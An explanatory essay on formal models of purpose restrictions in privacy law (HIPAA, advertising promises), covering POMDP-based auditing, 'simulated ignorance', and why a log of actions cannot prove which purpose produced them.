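# Why an observed action does not show which purpose produced it

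## What does it mean to act for a purpose, and what does an auditor see?

People and organisations often do the same thing for different reasons. A doctor may open a patient's file to plan a treatment or to find out what is wrong with a neighbour, and the hospital's computer records the same entry either way. Most of the time nobody needs to know the reason. But when a rule restricts purposes, the same act is lawful with one motive and a breach with another, so whoever enforces the rule has to infer the purpose from the action.

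Such rules, known as purpose restrictions, are common in privacy law and company privacy policies. A prominent American example is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations* (2002), guidance from the US health department, gives the principle that hospitals and others covered by the act may not use or disclose a patient's health information without the patient's authorisation, unless requiring it would needlessly obstruct care or certain other public benefits. The permitted purposes include treatment and billing but not gossip.

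Companies also bind themselves. Bank of America's policy let employees look at customer information for business purposes only, and Yahoo promised users of Yahoo! Mail Classic that it would not use the content of their stored messages for marketing. (Yahoo's promise is now history. IAPP's *Yahoo e-mail scans not new practice* (2013), a notice from an association of privacy professionals, relayed that Yahoo had been scanning email since 2011 to choose relevant advertisements, and that users may have noticed only when Yahoo told them to move to a newer version. A later policy, which Fox Business' *AOL, Yahoo Scan User Emails, Sell Data to Advertisers* describes, openly provides for analysing email content to personalise advertising.)

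The HIPAA and Bank of America rules limit the use of information to certain purposes, while Yahoo's prohibited one purpose. An auditor who finds that a doctor read a record for treatment can therefore conclude that she followed the rule, whereas finding that Yahoo read an email for marketing would have shown a violation.

Under both kinds of rule, the auditor has to establish a purpose from conduct alone. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), three computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to treat this problem formally in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. They wrote that a physician may perform exactly the same actions for different purposes, and so "the auditor can never be sure of the purposes behind an action." Software does not remove the difficulty. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks a log against a privacy policy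 and settles some clauses automatically, such as those about timing, but leaves clauses about purposes and beliefs to be checked by other means.

### What a log leaves out

Consider a commuter who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Her example introduces the terms we need to say exactly what the auditor is missing. The state of the world, rain or no rain, matters to her decision, but she cannot yet see it. She has only a belief state, the probabilities she gives to the possible states. Suppose she starts at a 30% chance of rain.

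Then she looks at the forecast, which is an observation, and revises her probability of rain. Suppose the forecast is for rain on 80% of days that turn out wet and 10% of days that turn out dry. After a forecast of rain, that probability becomes (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 77%. After a dry forecast, it falls to about 9%.

Her purpose is to reach work dry and, if possible, with her hands free. A reward function turns this purpose into numbers by scoring each action in each state. Suppose carrying the umbrella scores 6 in any weather, and leaving it at home scores 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is p, leaving it scores 10 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 6 when p is below 0.4. So her best rule is to carry the umbrella when she thinks the chance of rain is above 40% and otherwise to leave it.

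That rule is her strategy. It gives an action for every belief state she might be in, including the ones she never reaches. On Tuesday the forecast is for rain and she takes the umbrella, but her strategy also determines what she would have done after a dry forecast or with no forecast. With no forecast, she would have put the chance of rain at 30% and left the umbrella behind.

Tuesday's log records only that she looked at the forecast, saw rain, and took the umbrella. Her neighbour, who checks the forecast out of habit and carries an umbrella every day, produces the same log. The difference between them would show on a day with a dry forecast, when she would leave her umbrella at home and her neighbour would still carry one.

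Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013), in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, work with the general version of this set-up, a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a standard model of an agent (a person, an organisation or a computer system) that acts over and over without seeing the whole state of the world. Actions may now change the state as well as earn rewards, so the agent has to look ahead. It tries to maximise its expected total discounted reward,

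E[u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …],

where u₀, u₁ and so on are the rewards from successive actions and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. A strategy is a function from belief states to actions. An optimal strategy is one that no other strategy beats on this measure, and it has to pass that test from every possible belief state, not just from those that the agent happens to occupy.

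An execution is what the agent does and observes on one occasion, and the log is the auditor's record of it. Even a complete log of n actions shows the strategy at no more than n of infinitely many belief states. The log also doesn't contain the reward function, which is how Tschantz and colleagues model the purpose that a restriction refers to.

### Plans and results

In these papers, an action is for a purpose when the agent chose it as part of a plan to serve that purpose as well as possible. In the model, this means that the agent picked a strategy because it was optimal for the purpose's reward function, and that the strategy prescribed the action.

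The idea comes from philosophy, chiefly Richard Taylor's *Action and Purpose* (1966). According to *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012), Taylor explained at length why planning matters to the meaning of purpose but gave no formal model. The paper adds that he insisted on distinguishing an action's purpose, which is the effect the agent wanted, from all the effects it brings about.

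Elizabeth Anscombe, who began the modern philosophical discussion of intention, held that the intention of an action is the answer to the question of why the agent did it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought agents know "without observation" what purpose their behaviour serves. An auditor has to rely almost entirely on observation, and so is badly placed to identify that purpose.

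Agents may not always have this privileged knowledge either. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes Ayesha, who kisses Tom because it occurs to her instinctively that a kiss would console him. If she can explain the kiss at all, she has to work out her reason as she would work out someone else's. The kiss plainly has a purpose, so the planning account can cover it only if "planning" includes processes the planner doesn't notice.

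Most computer scientists who had worked on enforcing purpose restrictions looked at results instead. They generally did not define purpose, but on the reading that Tschantz and colleagues give, many of their methods treat an action as being for a purpose if it furthers that purpose, perhaps as one link in a chain of actions. (Jafari (2013), in *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies*, did offer a formal definition, one that ties purposes to workflows, the sequences of tasks by which an organisation does its business.)

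Judging an action's purpose by its result can go wrong when the action fails, as a medical example shows. An X-ray has not settled what is wrong with a patient, so the physician sends the record to a practice with a special technique for reading such images. In the 2012 paper's model of this case, the technique produces a diagnosis 80% of the time, a diagnosis scores 12 for the purpose of treatment, and no diagnosis scores 0. Sending the record therefore scores 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 on average, slightly less after discounting, and giving up scores 0, so a physician who cares only about treatment sends the record even though the technique may fail.

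On the planning account, an action's outcome does not affect its purpose, because the outcome comes after the choice. Suppose instead that an action must further a purpose in order to be for it. Then when the test fails, as it does one time in five, the physician did not send the record for treatment and has violated HIPAA through bad luck, even though she knew, wanted and did the same things as when the test works. A physician who refers patients only to collect a fee, meanwhile, would be acting "for treatment" whenever the test works.

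Under the planning account, an action can be for a purpose without being necessary to it. If either an MRI scan or a specialist's opinion would yield the diagnosis, neither is necessary, yet whichever the physician picks is for diagnosis. The account does exclude actions that contribute nothing to the purpose. When the X-ray already shows the problem and a second opinion would add nothing, someone planning purely for treatment would not send the record out. A purpose also need not have an end point. There is always more marketing to do, for example, so the model scores how well an action serves a purpose rather than just recording whether the purpose was achieved.

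### What people mean by "purpose"

These arguments rest on examples, and the people who write and read privacy policies might use the word "purpose" differently. Tschantz and colleagues therefore surveyed adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They offered 50 cents each and received 207 completed questionnaires. Each respondent read four short scenarios and answered, among other things, two factual questions about each one, whether the goal was treatment and whether the treatment worked. They dropped 20 people who got two or more of these questions wrong, which left 187.

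In every scenario, an invented hospital's policy allows sharing a patient's medical record with an outside specialist only for the purpose of treating that patient. A case worker makes a plan and, as part of it, shares a record with a specialist. The scenarios differ in whether the plan's only goal is to treat the patient or to reduce the hospital's costs, and in whether the specialist succeeds in treating the patient. The table shows how many respondents answered yes to each of the two questions that mattered.

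| Goal of the plan | Treatment | Did the case worker obey the policy? | Was the record shared for the purpose of treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 182 (97%) | 185 (99%) |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 177 (95%) | 183 (98%) |
| Reduce costs | Succeeded | 45 (24%) | 43 (23%) |
| Reduce costs | Failed | 31 (17%) | 38 (20%) |

The two accounts make the same predictions for the top and bottom rows, so only the middle rows can distinguish them. The results account predicts that people will see a violation when the case worker aimed at treatment and the treatment failed, but eight of the 187 saw one. It predicts that people will see compliance when the case worker aimed at saving money and the patient got better anyway, but 71% saw a violation.

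Success did have some effect on the answers. In the cost-cutting scenarios, 14 more people thought the case worker had obeyed the policy when the treatment worked than when it failed. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the difference on the purpose question is not. Changing the goal moved the answers by more than 70 percentage points on both questions.

The survey's respondents were volunteers from one website who judged a single kind of case. The researchers had warned them that arbitrary answers might cost them their payment, which may have encouraged some to guess at what the researchers wanted. These limitations seem unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points. The wording is a more serious concern. Every scenario mentions a plan and its "sole goal", and the researchers concede that people might have answered differently without being prompted to think about plans.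 Just before asking about purpose, the questionnaire also asked whether the treatment had succeeded, so it drew attention to results as well. But "sole goal" is nearly a synonym for "purpose", so agreement between the two is not very surprising. The survey gives firmer evidence that most people treat success as neither necessary nor sufficient when they judge purpose.

Evidence also suggests that ordinary usage is less tidy than either account. Experimental philosophers have found that people tend to call a bad side effect intended even when the person who caused it wasn't aiming for it, but don't do the same for good side effects. This is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. It concerns the word "intend" rather than "purpose", but Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that it conflicts with their model. Their survey did not vary whether respondents would think a policy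 good or bad.

A minority of respondents, between a sixth and a quarter, judged that the case worker had obeyed the rule in the cost-cutting scenarios. Some of their written comments suggest they counted sharing the record as being for treatment because a case worker who was planning for treatment would have shared it too, whatever this one had in mind. On this reading, a person obeys the rule if a hypothetical agent with the permitted purpose would have acted in the same way. The survey could not test this idea because the scenarios leave out whether such an agent would have shared the record.

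In all four scenarios, the case worker sends a patient's record to an outside specialist. Respondents could tell which case workers meant to treat the patient and which meant to cut costs only because the researchers had stated the goal in the text. The hospital's log would show the same entry each time, so an auditor who saw only the log could not tell which goal the case worker had.

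## How can the same advertisement be the best choice for two different purposes?

Two agents can plan perfectly for different purposes and still leave the same log. Tschantz and colleagues show this in their 2013 paper with an advertising network, a company that chooses which advertisements a website shows its visitors. The example is a simplified version of Yahoo's promise about email. The network has a database of potential visitors that includes their gender. To improve its public image and satisfy regulators, it has adopted a privacy policy that prohibits using gender for marketing. Some advertisements work better on women and others on men, so the network could benefit from breaking the policy, and auditors have a reason to check that it complies.

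### What the network would do without the promise

The network can choose from three advertisements, ad1, ad2 and ad3. The table shows how well each serves the purpose of marketing. The scores could stand for how often people click on an ad, or for how much they liked it in market research.

| Advertisement | Score if the visitor is a woman | Score if the visitor is a man |
|---|---|---|
| ad1 | 9 | 3 |
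| ad2 | 7 | 7 |
| ad3 | 3 | 9 |

Only the first ad that a visitor sees earns anything. Before choosing that ad, the network can look the visitor up in its database. The lookup earns 0 and doesn't change the visitor, but it may change what the network believes, just as the forecast changed what the commuter with the umbrella believed.

The example can be written as a POMDP with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 states. Each state combines the visitor's actual gender (two possibilities), the gender in the database (woman, man or no entry), and the ad the visitor has already seen (one of the three, or none). The network never observes the visitor's actual gender, but a lookup gives it the other two parts, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 possible observations. At the start, the network believes that half of all visitors are women, that this visitor has not yet seen an ad, and that any entries in the database are correct.

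The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward that comes one step later counts for nine-tenths as much. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing explain discounting as people's preference for getting rewards sooner, and compare it to inflation. Looking up information carries no penalty of its own, but it delays the ad by one step and so reduces the value of the ad's rewards by a tenth.

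Suppose first that the network has made no promise about gender. Without a lookup, ad1 scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6 on average, ad3 also scores 6, and ad2 scores 7. If the network does the lookup and finds an entry, it can show ad1 to a woman or ad3 to a man and score 9 either way, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 after discounting. That is more than 7, so a network that expects to find an entry should look first. If there is no entry, the network shows ad2 and gets 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, less than the 7 it would have scored without looking.

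Whether the lookup pays therefore depends on how many visitors have a gender in the database, a figure that Tschantz and colleagues never give. Call this share r, and suppose that women and men are equally likely to have an entry, so that a missing entry is no clue to gender. Looking first is then worth

0.9 × (9r + 7(1 − r)) = 6.3 + 1.8r,

which is more than 7 when r is above 0.7/1.8, or about 39%. This threshold isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's numbers. The plan that Tschantz and colleagues call optimal for the unrestricted network starts with a lookup, and so it tacitly assumes a database at least that complete.

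Gathering information is worthwhile only when its benefit exceeds the penalty for gathering it, as Kaelbling (1998) explains in a standard treatment of POMDPs. This principle can also favor showing an ad without looking the visitor up. If 90% of visitors were women, showing ad1 straight away would score 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4, while looking visitors up would score at most 8.1, even with a complete database. Tschantz and colleagues mention the extreme case of a network that believes all its visitors are women, whatever its database contains. That network would show everyone ad1 and never look anyone up.

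### Planning as if gender were unknown

The network can keep its promise and still look up a record, because the database may return gender alongside other information that the network is free to use. An auditor therefore has to determine whether the gender in the record influenced the choice of ad, not just whether the network opened the record.

Tschantz and colleagues start from the idea that using information means acting on a distinction. A network that ignores gender therefore treats "woman, no ad yet" and "man, no ad yet" as the same observation. To model this, they merge all observations in the original POMDP that differ only in the forbidden information. In the advertising example, "woman, no ad yet", "man, no ad yet" and "no entry, no ad yet" become a single observation. This reduces the 12 observations to four, which differ only in which ad, if any, the visitor has seen.

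Nothing else in the model changes. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor stay as they were, and the visitor still has a gender that affects how well each ad does. The probability of a merged observation is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If ν(o) is the probability of observation o after a given action and in a given state, then a merged group C has the probability

ν(C) = Σ ν(o), summing over every o in C.

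The network then updates its beliefs as if it had learned that some member of the group occurred, but not which one. Tschantz and colleagues call planning in this altered model "simulated ignorance." The network may well know the visitor's gender, but it has to choose as if it did not know and could not find out.

Bayes' rule confirms that a lookup is now useless. For a visitor who hasn't seen an ad, the merged observation is certain to occur whether she is a woman or he is a man. After the lookup, the probability that the visitor is a woman is therefore (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5, the same as before. The network has these options:

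| Plan under simulated ignorance | Expected score for marketing |
|---|---|
| Show ad1 at once | 6 |
| Show ad2 at once | 7 |
| Show ad3 at once | 6 |
| Look up the visitor, then show ad2 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |

The best permitted plan is to show ad2 immediately, and a compliant network will do this for every visitor. If the database covered everyone, compliance would reduce the network's earnings per visitor from 8.1 to 7, or about 14%, which gives it a reason to cheat and makes auditing necessary.

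The auditor has some discretion over which observations to merge. The policy might forbid only using whether the database lists the visitor as a woman or a man, and still let the network use whether there is an entry. The auditor would then merge "woman" with "man" but keep "no entry" separate. With the beliefs in the example, the network still shows ad2. But Tschantz and colleagues point out that if the database were much more likely to lack an entry for women than for men, the network might show ad1 to visitors without an entry.

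To see how large this effect could be, suppose that half of visitors are women, and that the database has an entry for 90% of men but only 10% of women. A visitor with no entry is then a woman with probability 0.9, and a visitor with an entry is a man with probability 0.9. Showing ad1 to visitors with no entry and ad3 to the rest scores 8.4 on average. Looking first is worth 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.56, which is more than showing ad2 at once. So the network would look everyone up and show ad1 mostly to women and ad3 mostly to men, without using the contents of any gender entry. This seems to defeat the point of the promise. When gaps in the data correlate with gender, an auditor has good reason to merge all three observations.

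### A network that wants kickbacks

The kickback network has the same three ads and the same database, but it chooses ads to collect kickbacks, not for marketing. Kickbacks are payments from advertisers to the network, or to someone who works there, for showing their ads. Tschantz and colleagues suggest this rival purpose but give no figures, so the payments here are invented: 1 for ad1, 5 for ad2 and 2 for ad3. The payment for each ad is the same for every visitor and applies only to the first ad the visitor sees.

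The motive is plausible. Digiday reports that a former executive of the advertising group WPP has accused its media-buying arm, GroupM, of systematically keeping rebates owed to its clients. WPP disputes his account.

The kickback network also shows ad2 immediately. Doing so is worth 5, more than showing either of the other ads. Looking up the visitor first and then showing ad2 is worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because the payments don't depend on gender and the lookup just causes delay.

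Both networks stop there because no further action would earn either of them anything, and Tschantz and colleagues require an agent planning for a purpose to stop once nothing more serves it. Without this rule, a network could show more ads or do pointless lookups afterwards and its plan would still count as optimal. The compliant network and the kickback network therefore produce the same log, [ad2].

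The compliant network's 7 and the kickback network's 5 are not comparable, because one might measure clicks and the other money. Each network's choice depends only on how it ranks its own options. The payments here are invented, but any others would give the same result as long as ad2 paid the most.

Tschantz and colleagues note that the two purposes lead to the same log only if ad2 "just so happens" to be the best ad for kickbacks too. If the advertiser behind ad3 paid the most, the kickback network would show ad3, which scores 6 for marketing under simulated ignorance, when ad2 would have scored 7. The log would then show that the network was not compliant. *Formalizing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, a poster by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, presents the example this way, with the ads renamed A, B and C. Their audit detects a violation when the network shows A or C, which each suit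 one gender, but not when it shows B, the middle ad.

If each of the three advertisers were equally likely to pay the largest kickback, the best ad for kickbacks would also be the best permitted ad for marketing one time in three, so the argument doesn't require much of a coincidence. The match could also be deliberate, since someone who wanted kickbacks and knew how the audit worked could ask the advertiser behind ad2 for them.

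The unrestricted network can also produce this log. It has the same purpose as the compliant network but is willing to use gender to serve it. When fewer than 39% of visitors have an entry in the database, a lookup isn't worth the delay, so the network shows ad2 immediately. If that share rose above 39%, it would start looking visitors up.

The kickback network never uses anyone's gender, so it hasn't broken the promise as a visitor to the website would read it. But it has broken a stricter rule, which requires the network to choose ads for marketing and to do so without using gender. Tschantz and colleagues apply their definitions of compliance to this stricter rule. They say it is better suited to an internal compliance officer auditing employees than to a policy written for the public. If one employee picked the ads, the company would want her to pick them for its marketing, within the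 limits of its privacy policy, and not for whoever was bribing her.

### Why one action does not fix a strategy

The compliant network and the kickback network follow different rules, even though they act alike in the same situation. The difference appears once the network's beliefs about its visitors change.

Let p be the share of women that the network believes there to be among its visitors, so that p is 0.5 in the original example. Under simulated ignorance, p is the only thing about a new visitor that bears on the choice of ad. The average scores for marketing are

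- ad1: 9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p
- ad2: 7
- ad3: 3p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 6p

The value of each ad is a straight line when plotted against p. Kaelbling shows that the same is true of each plan in any POMDP with two states, where a single number describes the agent's belief. The best plan at each belief is the one whose line is highest there, so the range of beliefs splits into intervals with one best plan in each. In the advertising example, ad1 is better than ad2 when 3 + 6p is greater than 7, that is, when p is above 2/3. Ad3 is better than ad2 when p is below 1/3. Ad2 is therefore the best permitted choice only when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, with ties at the two ends.

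The kickback network's payments don't depend on who the visitor is, so its best choice is ad2 at every value of p. The table compares the two networks.

| Believed share of women (p) | ad1 | ad2 | ad3 | Compliant network shows | Kickback network shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7 | 8.4 | ad3 | ad2 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 7 | 7.2 | ad3 | ad2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | ad2 | ad2 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 7 | 5.4 | ad2 | ad2 |
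| 0.7 | 7.2 | 7 | 4.8 | ad1 | ad2 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 7 | 3.6 | ad1 | ad2 |

A compliant network can show ad1 to everyone when p is 0.7 without breaking its promise. Simulated ignorance limits what the network can learn about a particular visitor but doesn't change its starting beliefs, which might come from general audience figures for the website. The action therefore has to be judged together with those beliefs, since ad1 can be the right choice on a website with a mostly female audience but suspicious on one with an even mix.

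The compliant strategy thus has three parts, and the kickback strategy has one. They agree when p is between 1/3 and 2/3 and disagree over the remaining two-thirds of the range. The log in the example covers only p = 0.5, the midpoint of the interval where they agree, so it would be the same under either strategy.

Suppose the log is complete, and the auditor knows the marketing scores and the network's starting beliefs and can calculate every optimal plan exactly. She can then prove that a network planning for marketing without using gender would show ad2. But to establish the network's purpose, she needs to prove the converse, that any network showing ad2 was planning for marketing without using gender. The kickback network is a counterexample because it shows ad2 for a different purpose.

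The 2012 paper's example of a physician who can send X-rays to an outside practice is similar, although Tschantz and colleagues describe it as more extreme. The physician owns the practice, so he might send a record for treatment or for profit. They model profit as a reward of 9 each time he sends a record, and say that the same strategy, not just the same actions, is optimal for both purposes. If that were right, no situation in the model could distinguish the two motives.

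But the numbers in Tschantz and colleagues' model don't support the claim. In the model, the first X-ray is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. When it is, a physician planning for treatment has no reason to send the record, but one planning for profit would still send it, because the profit reward is 9 for sending the record and 0 for making the diagnosis. Both physicians would do the same thing, which is to send the record, only for the one patient in ten whose first X-ray is not enough. The log that Tschantz and colleagues call inconclusive comes from one of these patients.

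## What can an auditor conclude from a log of actions?

The compliant network and the kickback network both show ad2 and stop. Whether both obeyed the rule depends on the definition of obeying, and Tschantz and colleagues offer two in their 2013 paper.

Under the cognitive definition, an agent complies if and only if it selected its strategy by optimising the model with merged observations. An advertising network complies if it scored its options by how well they served marketing, as though it could not learn the visitor's gender, and adopted its strategy because it scored best. The kickback network chose its strategy by comparing payments, so it does not comply.

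The behaviourist definition concerns only the execution. An agent complies if some optimal strategy for the merged model would have produced the same actions, given the agent's starting beliefs and the observations it received. The kickback network complies under this definition, because an optimal strategy would also have shown ad2 and stopped.

Using only the log and her model, an auditor can work out which actions a given strategy would have produced. She starts with the agent's first belief state and finds the action that the strategy gives for it. Then she takes the next observation from the log, replaces it with its merged group, updates the beliefs, and finds the next action. She repeats these steps for each later observation.

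The auditor has no such method for the cognitive definition, which depends on how the agent selected its strategy. As *Privacy through Accountability* points out, a hospital's audit log shows what its doctors did, but the hospital has no access to the programs "running inside their minds." To prove cognitive compliance from the log, the auditor would have to rule out every other process that could have led to the same actions. The kickback network is one such process. Some others involve no planning; for example, a programmer might have set the system to show everyone ad2 because he liked the picture. Recording the lookups and ads in more detail would not help, because all these networks did the same things.

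### How the audit works

Tschantz and colleagues therefore base their auditing algorithm, Audit, on the behaviourist definition. The auditor supplies a POMDP whose reward function represents the purpose, a rule for which observations to merge, the agent's starting beliefs, and the log. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. It merges the observations that differ only in the forbidden information.
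2. It calculates the best value that an agent could achieve from each belief state in the merged model. Exact calculation is often impractical, so the algorithm uses a solver that gives a lower and an upper bound.
3. It takes the first action in the log and calculates the most that this action could be worth. If that is less than the lower bound on the best achievable value, it flags the log and stops.
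4. Otherwise it updates the beliefs, using the merged group that contains the next observation, and repeats step 3 for the next action. If it reaches the end without flagging anything, the log passes.

The value of an action a in a belief state β is

Q*(β, a) = R(β, a) + γ Σ N(C) V*(β′), summing over every merged group C.

Here R is the agent's expected immediate reward, N(C) is the probability that the next observation falls in group C, β′ is the belief state that would follow, and V* is the best value achievable from β′. The formula assumes the agent will act as well as possible from then on, so a bad action late in the log doesn't count against earlier ones.

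The advertising example is small enough to solve exactly. At the start, the best achievable value is 7, from showing ad2 at once.

| Log | First action is worth | Best achievable value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ad1] | 6 | 7 | Flag |
| [lookup, ad2] | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | 7 | Flag |
| [ad2] | 7 | 7 | Pass |

In the second log, Audit flags the lookup and stops before it reaches the ad, which was the right one. An unrestricted network that looks up a visitor and finds no entry will produce this log, but so will a network that looks up every visitor out of habit and always shows ad2. The flag shows only that the network incurred a delay that would have gained a compliant planner nothing. If the database also held something useful that the network was allowed to use, such as the visitor's language, a lookup could be worth the delay. The auditor would have to include that in her model, and Audit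 might then not flag the lookup.

An action can also be useless without reducing the network's reward. If the network shows ad2 and then looks the visitor up, there is no reward left to delay. The lookup is worth 0, the most the network can still achieve, so it passes step 3.

Tschantz and colleagues exclude such actions by requiring an agent to stop once nothing more serves its purpose, a rule they call non-redundancy. They add an action called stop, which earns nothing and changes nothing, so it is worth 0. Any other action is redundant if it is worth no more than stopping. They extend Audit to flag redundant actions as well as inferior ones, so [ad2, lookup] fails, while ad2 followed by stop still passes.

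### What a flag and a pass prove

Two theorems state what the auditor may infer. The first, soundness, says that if Audit flags a log, the agent did not follow an optimal strategy for the merged model, and so violated both definitions. The proof is a chain of inequalities. For the action that Audit flags,

true value of the action ≤ its upper bound < lower bound on the best value ≤ true best value.

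The action was therefore worse than another action available to the agent. Using bounds instead of exact values can't cause a false flag, because both bounds favour the agent.

For the same reason, rough bounds can make Audit miss a violation. Suppose the solver's bounds lie 0.4 on either side of the true values. The lower bound on the best value is then 6.6, and the lookup could be worth as much as 0.9 × 7.4 = 6.66, so [lookup, ad2] passes. Audit still flags [ad1], which could be worth at most 6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 6.36. With a more accurate solver, Audit would flag both.

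Greater accuracy doesn't always help an auditor detect redundant actions. A useless action at the end of a log is worth exactly 0, but the standard approximation method that Tschantz and colleagues used to implement their 2012 algorithm gives an upper bound on its value that always stays above 0. They acknowledge that this approximate version cannot detect an action whose only fault is redundancy.

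By the second theorem, qualified completeness, any agent whose log passed would satisfy the behaviourist definition if Audit could solve the model exactly. The theorem is qualified because no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly.

This theorem seems slightly too strong. A strategy gives one action for each belief state, so an agent that switches between two equally good actions in the same belief state isn't following any single strategy. The 2012 algorithm checks that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. The 2013 pseudocode leaves this check out, so it would pass an agent that switches, even with an exact solver. Adding the check back would fix this.

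Neither theorem allows the auditor to infer a purpose from a pass. In 2012, Tschantz and colleagues explained why by comparing the behaviours that could have produced the log with those that an agent planning for the purpose might show. If no behaviour is in both sets, the auditor can rule the purpose out. But even if such an agent might show every behaviour that could have produced the log, the auditor can't confirm the purpose, because an agent with another purpose might show the same behaviour. Tschantz and colleagues consider such rival purposes so likely in any realistic case that proving compliance is "practically impossible."

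An incomplete log makes it harder to rule out a purpose, because more behaviours could have produced the same log. Suppose the network's log records ads but not lookups. The entry [ad2] could come from a network that showed ad2 at once, or from an unrestricted network that looked the visitor up, found no entry and fell back on ad2. Since one of these behaviours is permitted, the auditor has to accept the log.

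Research on plan recognition aims to list or rank the possible purposes instead of testing one. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) identifies the set of goals that explain a series of observed actions. Given [ad2], that set would include both marketing and kickbacks. Their later paper, *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, infers a probability for each possible goal, and Audit resembles that method.

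An auditor can express her suspicion as a probability, but that probability depends on what she suspected beforehand. Suppose she thinks that one network in ten plans for kickbacks and the rest comply, and that each of the three advertisers is equally likely to pay the most. After seeing ad2, she should lower her probability of kickbacks to (0.1 × 1/3) / (0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1), or about 3.6%. If she already knows that ad2's advertiser pays the most, both kinds of network were certain to show ad2, so seeing it leaves her probability at 10%.

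### Four explanations for a flag

A flag rules out one explanation of the log, namely that the agent optimised the auditor's merged model from the starting beliefs she gave it. Tschantz and colleagues list four alternatives, each of which could account for the log [ad1]:

- The agent had another purpose. Perhaps the advertiser behind ad1 pays the largest kickback.
- The agent used forbidden information. Perhaps the network already knew from some unlogged source that this visitor was a woman.
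- The agent used a different model of the world. Perhaps its market research gives ad1 a higher score than the auditor's does.
- The agent optimised poorly. Perhaps it compared ad1 with ad3, found that they tied, and never considered ad2.

People usually count only the first two as breaking a purpose restriction. Tschantz and colleagues say that all four should concern an auditor and deserve further investigation. That is reasonable for a company checking on its own staff, but a regulator deciding whether to impose a fine would want to know which one applied. *Privacy through Accountability* is accordingly more cautious and calls a mismatch between the log and the model a "potential violation".

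An auditor may flag an agent that has done nothing wrong because the two hold different beliefs. Suppose the network has good evidence that 80% of the website's visitors are women. It may then properly show ad1 to everyone, since ad1 scores 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, compared with 7 for ad2. An auditor who assumes an even mix of women and men calculates a score of 6 for ad1 and flags the log.

This network complies under the cognitive definition, but the soundness theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem assumes that the auditor and the agent start with the same beliefs. If the auditor corrects her starting belief to 80%, Audit reverses its verdicts. It passes [ad1] and flags [ad2], which is worth 7 when the network could have had 7.8. Audit would then catch a kickback network that shared the 80% belief and still showed ad2, although it would have passed that network when she assumed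 an even mix. The auditor therefore has to find out what the network believed, which the log doesn't record.

### "Only for" and "not for" rules

The meaning of a verdict also depends on whether the rule permits only certain purposes (an "only for" rule, like HIPAA's) or prohibits one (a "not for" rule, like Yahoo's). Tschantz and colleagues show in the 2012 paper that the auditor can use the same algorithm for both, but that a flag has opposite meanings under the two kinds of rule.

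| Rule | Purpose the auditor tests | If Audit flags the log | If the log passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Treatment | The agent broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit | Profit | The agent obeyed the rule | Inconclusive |

In both rows, a flag means that the agent wasn't planning for the purpose tested. That violates the "only for" rule but complies with the "not for" rule. To obey a "not for" rule, an agent only has to ignore the prohibited purpose, not work against it, so a physician may make money from a referral as long as he didn't plan it for the money.

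A pass under a "not for" rule means the prohibited purpose could explain the log. Since this will happen often, Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the auditor investigate only those logs that no permitted purpose can explain. For an "only for" rule, they advise against also checking whether a prohibited purpose could explain logs that the permitted purpose already explains. This check would give the auditor more cases to investigate, and in each one the agent could point to the permitted purpose.

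Rules about information are looser than rules about actions, because there are two ways to obey them. A network that has promised not to use gender for marketing can market without using gender, or pursue a purpose other than marketing. A hospital that may use records only for treatment can use them for treatment, or do something else without using them. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Audit checks only the first way in each case. The second way allows an unlimited range of other purposes, although in a field such as healthcare the auditor may be able to test a short list (treatment, billing, research and training) one by one.

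The advertising example shows how much this matters. Tschantz and colleagues don't apply the looser rule to it, but they give enough numbers to do so. Suppose the database has an entry for every visitor and half the visitors are women. The auditor can test for marketing without gender by running Audit with gender merged, and for marketing with gender by running it with nothing merged.

| Log | Marketing without gender | Marketing with gender |
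|---|---|---|
| [ad2] | Possible | Ruled out (7 against 8.1) |
| [lookup finds a woman, ad2] | Ruled out (6.3 against 7) | Ruled out (7 against 9) |
| [lookup finds a woman, ad1] | Ruled out (6.3 against 7) | Possible |

The middle log breaks the stricter rule, which requires the network to choose ads for marketing and without using gender. But it also indicates that the network kept its public promise. A network using gender for marketing would have shown ad1 once it knew that the visitor was a woman, so this network either had some other purpose or planned badly. The auditor should investigate the last log because it fits the prohibited use of gender and collecting kickbacks would not explain it. A network that wanted only kickbacks would have skipped the lookup. This does not prove a violation, since the network could have had a purpose she hasn't thought of.

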